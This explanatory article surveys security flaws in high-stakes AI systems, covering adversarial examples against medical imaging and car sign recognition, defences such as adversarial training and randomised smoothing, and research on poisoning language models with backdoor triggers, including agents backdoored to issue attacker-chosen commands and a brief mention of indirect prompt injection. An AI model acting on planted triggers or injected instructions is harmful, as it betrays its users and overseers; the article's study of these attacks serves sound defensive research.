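# Hidden security flaws in high-stakes AI systems, and how law could require security by design

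## What makes an AI system's security flaws hard to see?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns the data it receives into predictions, recommendations, text or actions. Most AI systems depend on machine learning, a method in which a computer derives rules from examples because nobody could write them by hand. Hospitals use such systems to sort and read scans, and banks use them to judge loan applications. Like any software, they can contain vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality (the secrecy of its data), its integrity (the correctness of its results) or its availability. Machine learning adds a kind of vulnerability that older software does not have. It comes from the learning process rather than a faulty line of code, and a system that has it can still pass all its ordinary tests.

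### Models, weights and systems

Such a system is built around a model. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from input data. A model that analyses chest X-rays receives each image as a grid of brightness values. It combines these values, layer after layer, with its weights, which are typically millions of numbers, to produce a score for each condition it is designed to detect, such as a collapsed lung.

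The weights start out random, so the scores are useless until the system is trained. In training, developers feed in an image whose correct label they know. A formula called the loss function measures how far off the score was, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This is repeated over the examples until the scores are good. Nobody picks the individual weights, and a single weight seldom means anything a person could understand.

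An AI model works only as part of a larger system. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, whose radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year. The scanner sends each image to an image store. A commercial model searches the image for ten findings, and the system gives the scan one of four urgency levels. A collapsed lung counts as critical, for example, and an enlarged heart as urgent. A display then lists the most urgent scans first, and a doctor opens them in that order and signs the reports. The median critical scan was reported 563 minutes into a reporting session when doctors worked without AI and took scans in order of arrival, compared with 19 minutes with AI. There were only 28 critical scans, and the times were measured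 from the start of the session, not from the patient's arrival. The software also helped to draft the reports, so sorting alone does not explain the gain.

The AI system is this whole chain, and the model is one link in it. This matters for security because the harm a wrong score does depends on what happens next. At Changi, doctors removed at least one of the model's suggestions in 47% of cases. But they could correct a scan only after opening it, and the software had already set the order of the scans. A collapsed lung that the model scored as normal would wait with the normal scans, for which the median wait was 64 minutes. Sridharan and colleagues add that departments with fewer radiologists may choose to leave normal scans until even later.

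The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists how to handle such wrongly demoted scans as an open question. It also shows why hospitals will want to take the risk. Software that reordered the list cut reporting time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notice. The gain comes from letting the model control the order, which is also what an attacker would want to control.

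### Why there is no line of code to fix

Medical imaging software has many ordinary bugs. In June 2025 NHS England (2025) warned health organisations about one in MicroDicom, a program for viewing scans. The program could write data outside the memory reserved for it, so an attacker who got someone to open a specially made image file could run their own code on that computer. The fix was to install version 2025.3 or later. BeyondMachines' *Critical Orthanc DICOM Server Vulnerabilities Expose Healthcare Systems to RCE and DoS* describes nine bugs in an open-source image server, which are fixed by upgrading to version 1.12.11. Such a bug can do great damage and go unnoticed for years, but its cause is in particular lines of code. Once someone finds it, a programmer rewrites those lines, the supplier issues a new version, and a hospital can check which version it runs.

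In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, published a notice about a whole class of models rather than a particular product. It covered every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that is a neural network, the layered type of model described above, and was trained by gradient descent. An attacker who can influence what such a model has to classify can, with enough effort, make it return a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC placed the vulnerability in the algorithm itself and knew of no specific practical solution. It wrote that training on manipulated examples makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. The notice listed no vendors. CERT/CC noted that vendors tend not to disclose which learning algorithms they use, which leaves customers unsure whether the notice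 applies to them.

This counts as a vulnerability even though every line of the program does what its author meant, because a vulnerability doesn't require a coding mistake. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy.

As far as anyone can tell, a security flaw in an AI model lies in its weights taken together. The model's program code is fairly short and mostly consists of multiplication and addition, so an inspector who reads it learns almost nothing about how the model will treat a given image. Developers who discover a failure can retrain the model on examples of it, and this often helps. But retraining also shifts the other weights, so the old test results no longer strictly hold for the new model.

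Organisations can often audit open-source software for weaknesses, but they may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). This also makes it easier to hide a flaw on purpose, such as a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

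### Average behaviour and the worst case

If inspection does not work, developers can test the system instead. They hold back some labelled examples during training and use them afterwards as a test set. The urgency levels at Changi had been tested this way on 20,944 X-rays. Depending on the level, the system identified 82% to 93% of the scans that belonged there and correctly excluded 91% to 99% of those that did not.

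Figures like these are averages over the patients who happened to come in. They predict future performance fairly well as long as future patients and machines resemble past ones, but sometimes these change without anyone intending to cause errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different from those in the training data. The averages are even less reliable for predicting performance under attack, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random.

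A model's test score doesn't measure how easily an attacker can make it fail. Suppose a medical imaging model misreads one image in a thousand, giving it a test score of 99.9%. An ordinary patient has a 0.1% chance of a wrong result, but an attacker who can test images privately until the model misreads one, and then submit that image, will succeed nearly every time.

The mathematics makes the gap plain. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, f(θ, x) for the model's output and L for the loss. Training looks for weights that make

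average of L(f(θ, x), y) over the examples

as small as possible. The attacker takes one input x and looks for an altered version x′, no further from x than some small distance ε, that makes

L(f(θ, x′), y)

as large as possible. A low average puts no useful limit on that maximum. Nor can a bigger test set close the gap by brute force. A modest grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million brightness values. If each may go up one step, go down one step or stay put, the image has 3 to the power of one million near neighbours, and the test set contains perhaps one of them.

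A high average score can hide a lot of inconsistency in language models, which produce text and increasingly also interpret images, even when no one is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted as solved only if a model got all four variants right on each of four tries, 16 correct answers in all, the five models' average fell to 86%.

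Part of that drop is arithmetic, since small error rates compound over sixteen tries. The pattern of errors is more informative. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three every time. In one group, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, and a tester who had chosen one of the other three would have seen almost nothing wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so their percentages do not describe everyday use, and they measured reliability, not resistance to attack. Still, a random test tends to miss isolated failures next to inputs that work perfectly, while a patient search tends to find them.

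Developers may have to give up some accuracy to make an AI system more robust. Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. They report that systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, and that tuning for robustness may reduce accuracy. Most defences are in use because they have worked so far. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers can often give for their methods under stated conditions.

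### Who is attacking, and with what access

No one can judge whether an AI model is secure without first specifying the attacker. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy. In the hospital, an extortionist might want to stop the sorting. Someone who wants to hurt a patient or discredit the hospital might want a collapsed lung labelled normal. Someone else might want to know whether a neighbour's scan was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with one rare disease, finding the scan there would reveal the neighbour's diagnosis. For models that generate text or images, the classification adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the maker's restrictions on the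 output.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and structure, while one with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who know the design but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that normal users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would fare against the strongest opponent. Attackers with black-box access can sometimes use queries to build an approximate copy of a model and then examine the copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has white-box access.

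Access also includes what the attacker can change. A patient can wear or carry something that shows up in the image but cannot alter the model's weights, while an employee of the software supplier might be able to alter the weights without going near the hospital. A defence that works against the patient may be useless against the employee, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated threat model. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that researchers had tested only against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

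### Where attacks enter

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition dates from March 2025, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For people who defend AI systems or write rules for them, the most useful way to group attacks is by where the attacker gets in.

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | In the chest-scan system |
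|---|---|---|
| Input | The item that the finished model has to judge (an evasion attack, using an adversarial example) | An altered X-ray of a collapsed lung scores as normal |
| Training data | The examples or their labels (data poisoning) | Bad examples in a shared image collection teach the model to miss a finding |
| Finished model | The weights (model poisoning) | An intruder replaces the model file on the hospital's server |
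| Connected documents | Text that a language model takes in while it works (indirect prompt injection) | A referral letter contains instructions aimed at an assistant that drafts reports |
| Suppliers | Data, models or code from outside the organisation | A free pre-trained model arrives with a backdoor |

The rows overlap. A supplier is often just the route by which poisoned data or a tampered model arrives, and a backdoor usually takes two steps, one during training to plant it and one afterwards to show the model the signal. Connected documents are a danger only where the system includes a language model, because such a model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The Changi system, as Sridharan and colleagues describe it, had no language-model assistant. A hospital that adds one gives attackers an entry point that its X-ray model did not have.

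Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, but a hospital cannot treat them separately from attacks on the AI model, because the two combine easily. The bugs in the image server let an attacker take it over by sending a malicious file. The attacker could then alter scans before the model receives them.

### What counts as high-stakes

These flaws matter most where a wrong output can harm people's health, liberty or livelihood, or interrupt a service many people depend on. Medicine is the main example here. In lending, a manipulated score can get a fraudulent loan approved or an honest applicant rejected. CERT/CC cites a March 2019 demonstration in which stickers on a closed road course made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. It also mentions printed eyeglass frames that make face recognition mistake the wearer for someone else; in police work, such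 a match could send officers to the wrong address. Operators of power grids and water supplies may use learned models to detect intruders in their networks, and researchers have built attack traffic that such models fail to flag. European Union law has its own category, the "high-risk AI system", which overlaps with this everyday sense of high stakes but is defined by a legal list.

In all of these cases the AI system is the target. Attacks that use AI as a tool are a separate subject. When a criminal has a chatbot write fraudulent e-mails or search a bank's software for bugs, the chatbot works as its user intends, and the victim may not own any AI. The two kinds of attack can overlap when the target is an AI agent, a system that can act by itself, for example by sending messages or running programs. An attacker who takes over a company's agent through a planted document can then use it to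 attack the rest of the company's network.

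## How can a small change to an input make a good model fail?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change d, no larger than the limit ε, that maximizes the loss L(f(θ, x + d), y).

Researchers measure the size of d in two main ways. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to that amount. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the same limit allows a big change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. Either limit is a rough substitute for the real requirement that a person would still give the altered image its old label.

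### Many small pushes in one direction

Early explanations blamed the complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that very simple models have the same weakness. A linear model multiplies each feature of the input (for an image, each brightness value) by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a score above zero means "collapsed lung" and a score below zero means "normal". The model has 10,000 features, each weight is 0.01 in size, and the attacker may shift each feature by 0.01. The attacker raises or lowers each feature, whichever reduces the score. One shift moves the score by only 0.0001, but all the shifts push the same way, so together they move it by

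0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

A score of +0.5 becomes −0.5, and the answer flips. In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. If the weights stay the same size, an attacker can move the score further in an image with more pixels, without changing any pixel by more than ε.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If a coin toss decided the direction of each shift, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 instead of 1. So a model can handle grainy images well and still fail under attack. Training on noise does not help much either. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, the networks still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial examples.

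Over short distances, a deep network behaves almost linearly, partly because engineers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. The attacker only has to know whether to raise or lower each pixel. Training uses a gradient that measures how the loss changes with each weight, and the same calculation, with the weights held fixed, measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The simplest attack changes every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and reduce the total change whenever it exceeds the limit.

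Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step attack on handwritten digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to a quarter of the full range. People could still read the digits easily. A network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score doesn't show that an input is safe.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the rival accounts. One holds that these examples lie in rare regions of the input space that ordinary data almost never reach. Another holds that models rely on features that predict the label but that a small change can destroy. The explanation matters for defence. If the problem is rare regions, better training might cover them with little loss of accuracy, whereas a model that gives up useful but fragile features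 will probably become less accurate.

### Why an attack on one model often works on another

An attacker who cannot read a model's weights cannot calculate its gradient directly. They can estimate it by sending many queries, or they can use a transfer attack, which means making an adversarial example on their own model and trying it on the target. Transfer attacks work because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to respond to similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads the others.

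In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such changes on seven large models that turn tissue images into features for diagnosing cancer. They used one model, UNI2-h, to make a single faint noise pattern, then added it to images they had not used to make the pattern. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12.27%. The same pattern cut Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%, although the researchers had not used either model's weights. An attacker with such a pattern would not need to compute a new one for each patient, but would still need a way to alter the image files before the model receives them.

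An attack designed on one model can also fail on another. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers usually design printed patches against a single model, and that these patches work poorly on other object detectors. It proposes designing a patch against several detectors at once. In the pathology experiments, too, a pattern that exploited one model's peculiarities did more harm to that model and less to the rest. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes an attack less reliable, but not impossible.

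### Road signs and real cars

A printed attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, so attackers simulate many such variations while they design the pattern. *Rogue Signs* (2018) described how small alterations to harmless signs and logos made a recognition model mistake them for traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. For several years, though, most researchers tested such attacks only on academic models.

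A broader test, presented at a security conference in February 2025, found that such attacks succeeded much less often than earlier papers had reported. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the recogniser. They drove four recent production cars past stop signs and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour. The attacks failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They succeeded on all three runs in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

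Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had removed it, until the car passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. Suppose the car takes ten independent looks and the attack succeeds 90% of the time on each. The sign then stays hidden on only 35% of approaches (0.9 to the power of 10). An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance per look would give it a 65% chance overall. But memory cannot explain everything, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while two attacks fooled one of the cars that had it.

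False signs have worked better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble logos or street art. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, and the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. In a survey, only 21% of people took the pictures for real signs. The researchers tested the effect on braking only in simulation, where the car stopped every time. In separate outdoor tests on an academic model, their fake stop sign worked 85.4% of the time in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

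A misread sign or a missed object does not always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection but had no effect when researchers ran the full system, including tracking, planning and control. Newer attacks target models that go straight from camera images to driving decisions. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planning models on one recorded drive, while a patch with a random texture did no systematic harm. Across all the recorded drives, however, one of the four planners lost at most 3.3% of its driving score to such patches. *Beyond Crash* (2026) steered a physical test vehicle by showing it patches on a phone screen. One patch turned the wheel 20.5 degrees to the left on average, and another turned it 13.1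 degrees to the right. This is good evidence that such control is possible, though a research vehicle lacks the safeguards of a production car.

### Medical images

An attacker inside a hospital network has an easier job than one with a printer because they can change the image file itself, and very small changes are enough. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests with ε = 0.004, which is about one brightness step out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Classification accuracy fell to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI scans. Attacks also work on models that interpret images and write about them. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports an attack success score of 0.672 on the open model InternVL and 0.408 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that Google has since replaced.

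Software may be able to detect changes that people cannot see. *LatAtk*, which proposes an attack concentrated on the diseased area, cites earlier findings that attacks on medical images need smaller changes than attacks on ordinary photographs but are easier to detect, because the changes spread far outside the diseased area. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector that alters each image slightly and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The paper reports unusually high detection rates, and its authors could not craft an attack that evaded the detector. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since other people may try harder.

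A forger can also change what the image shows, which may mislead the doctor as well as the model. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained image generators to add lung cancers to CT scans or to replace cancers with healthy-looking tissue. Three radiologists examined 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 29, 30 and 30 of the 30 scans with added cancers, and saw no cancer in 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 scans with cancers removed. An AI model that had won a $1 million competition did no better, misreading all 30 scans in the first group and 26 in the second.

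After a warning, the radiologists examined 20 more scans. The forgeries still succeeded in 60% or 70% of additions and 87% or 90% of removals, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. These rates are rough because that round had only five scans of each kind.

By 2026 a forger could make fake X-rays with ChatGPT instead of training a special generator. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists viewed 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only seven of the 17 noticed anything artificial before the researchers told them. Once they knew, they could tell real images from ones made with ChatGPT 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent reading by a doctor is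 therefore a good safeguard against changes that mislead only the model, but a much poorer one against forgeries.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on attacks. In adversarial training, developers search for a harmful change to each training example and then adjust the weights so that the model gets the altered example right. In symbols, they look for weights θ that make

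average of [ the largest L(f(θ, x + d), y) for any d up to size ε ]

as small as possible. The search inside the brackets makes training several times more expensive. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack for it and cut a network's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later researchers train against the stronger, many-step searches.

The standard scoreboard is RobustBench, which runs a fixed set of attacks against published models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 on the CIFAR collections and up to 4 on ImageNet.

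| Images | Most robust model, no attack | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

So even the best defended model in the easiest of these tests fails on about a quarter of attacked images. The last column somewhat overstates the loss of accuracy from defending a model, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

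Whether the added robustness justifies the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. On the CIFAR-10 figures, and assuming that an attack always defeats the ordinary model, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of inputs. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks. But an attacker picks the cases where a mistake does most damage, so counting all errors equally understates the value of the defence. A bank that expects deliberate fraud may reasonably choose differently from a clinic that mainly fears missed diagnoses.

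Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues, whose 2019 analysis Bunzel cites, argued that the tradeoff is inherent. For example, in a task where one feature is fairly reliable and thousands of others are each slightly informative, an ordinary model becomes very accurate by combining all the weak features. An attacker can reverse all of those weak features with tiny changes, so a robust model has to ignore them and loses the information they carry. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that robustness and accuracy could be reconciled if researchers defined robustness properly. The usual definition requires the same output for every input change within a set limit, which may be too rigid where the correct answer should change.

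People easily recognise most of these altered pictures, which suggests that accuracy and robustness can go together on many real tasks, even if Tsipras and colleagues are right about their example. Researchers have made progress in training models that have both, but a gap remains. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 trailed the best ordinary model of the time by 25 points, and by 2024 the gap was just under 14. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method intended to improve both accuracy and robustness.

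The figures for accuracy under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack can only lower them. Some defences scramble the gradient, which stops the usual search from finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models in 2020 and found lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Training against one type of change also gives limited protection against others. Talluri found that leading models' robustness to the worst type of change was 23.5 points below their average across several types. A dishonest supplier could also plant a backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example, which a standard set of attacks might not find.

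### Randomised smoothing and what a certificate covers

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. The system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean size below

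R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

can alter the winner, whatever method the attacker uses. R is called the certified radius. F is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. F(0.5) is 0, F(0.99) is about 2.33 and F(0.01) is about −2.33.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original and those of the altered input largely overlap. A change of size r can move the winner down the bell curve by at most r/s standard deviations, and the runner-up can climb by at most r/s. They draw level when

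F(pA) − r/s = F(pB) + r/s,

and solving for r gives the formula. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

That radius is small. In a grey X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, it would cover changing one pixel from black to white (size 1) but not two (size 1.41). If an attacker spread the change evenly, the radius would cover a shift in each pixel of about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Developers can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but noise also hides fine detail such as a small nodule, so they again give up accuracy for security.

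Each certificate applies to one input. The system estimates the probabilities from a sample of runs, often thousands, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level rather than with certainty. If no label is clearly the most probable, the system has to abstain and pass the case to a person. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model that consistently misreads a scan can have a large certified radius for the wrong diagnosis.

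Many realistic attacks fall outside the radius. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each by half the brightness range has a Euclidean size of 25, more than twenty times the radius in the example. Rotating an X-ray by a few degrees can also exceed the radius, although a doctor would see the same chest. Other certificates can cover a patch of limited area or a limited rotation, but each needs its own proof. A limit on pixel changes does little to stop instructions hidden in text that a language model reads.

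Smoothing would not help against the forged CT scans either. The added tumour is part of the image that the model receives, and a good model should report it. The hospital needs proof that the file is the one the scanner made. Mirsky and colleagues recommended that scanners attach a digital signature to every scan, so that viewing software can detect any later change. The standard file format already allowed this in 2019, but the team had never seen a hospital's image store use it. In 2026, the RSNA study still recommended adding cryptographic signatures when the image is captured.

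## How can poisoned training data plant a hidden behaviour?

Signing every scan protects the inputs to a finished model, but not the examples the model learned from. Slipping harmful examples into that training data is called data poisoning, and it requires no access to the hospital. Some poisoning only makes a model worse. The kind that is hardest to notice plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a signal that researchers call a trigger.

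### How a model learns a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a simple backdoor in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They also trained the network on thousands of correctly labelled digits without the patch. The network can fit both an ordinary 3 labelled 3 and a patched 3 labelled 7 only if its weights make the patch count strongly towards 7. After training, it read almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7. An ordinary test set would not reveal the backdoor, because it contains no patched digits.

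Language models learn from text in much the same way. Developers train them to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In the next stage, post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant. Further training on a smaller set is also called fine-tuning, and a hospital or bank might fine-tune a model on its own records.

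Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which an odd phrase always comes before a certain kind of text. A model trained on these documents can learn to link the two, because the link helps it predict them. Ordinary documents do not contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the link and keeps the model's behaviour normal when the phrase is absent.

### The 250-document experiment

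Until 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on that assumption larger models would be harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested the assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. Each model learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of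 a computing budget. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035%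 of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data in other settings too. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

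The main experiment only trained models to produce gibberish, which is harmless and probably easy to learn. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters or check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training. In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that write insecure code or bypass safety rules. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the exact number of documents.

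A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, it survived all of the clean post-training. In the most effective version, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three were pretrained on the same amount of text, so model size is a better explanation for the difference than training data.

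The result depended heavily on the trigger and the amount of poison. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for that version to 2,500 documents, the figure was only 1.4%, in a single training run. That was still ten times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment, although this test was also harder because the backdoor had to survive post-training. The number 250 is best read as a result about one easy behaviour, and an attacker who wants something more complicated probably needs more documents.

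### Model size, share and clean data

Other researchers have found that model size does matter. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data containing a small fraction of poison. The larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster. There may be exceptions, since the Gemma-2 family appeared to show the opposite trend in the 2024 version of the paper. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an older experiment that used 100 poisoned examples for every model. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended mistakes as one with 770 million.

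This conflicts with the 250-document result less than it seems to, because Souly and colleagues also gave larger models more clean text. They suggest that the two changes may roughly cancel out, since a larger model learns more from each poisoned example while the extra clean text slightly weakens the poison's effect.

Experiments in which the outcome depended on the share of poisoned data are harder to explain. They grew out of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In it, a model (the teacher) with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A second model (the student) trained on those lists becomes fond of owls too. This worked well only when teacher and student started from the same base model, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

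In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that crosses between unrelated models. A teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday requests. Student models from other developers picked up the preference even after filters removed every answer that seemed to hint at it. GPT-4.1, trained on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in about 80% of responses to the relevant questions. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000.

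Clarke and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they call homeopathic learning. They took 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that had instructions to answer in German. No list contained a German word, but every request for a list contained the same user name. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, made for other users by the teacher model without those instructions, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a question contained the name, and never if it did not. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. An inspector who tested the poisoned lists by training a model on them alone would therefore have found nothing wrong.

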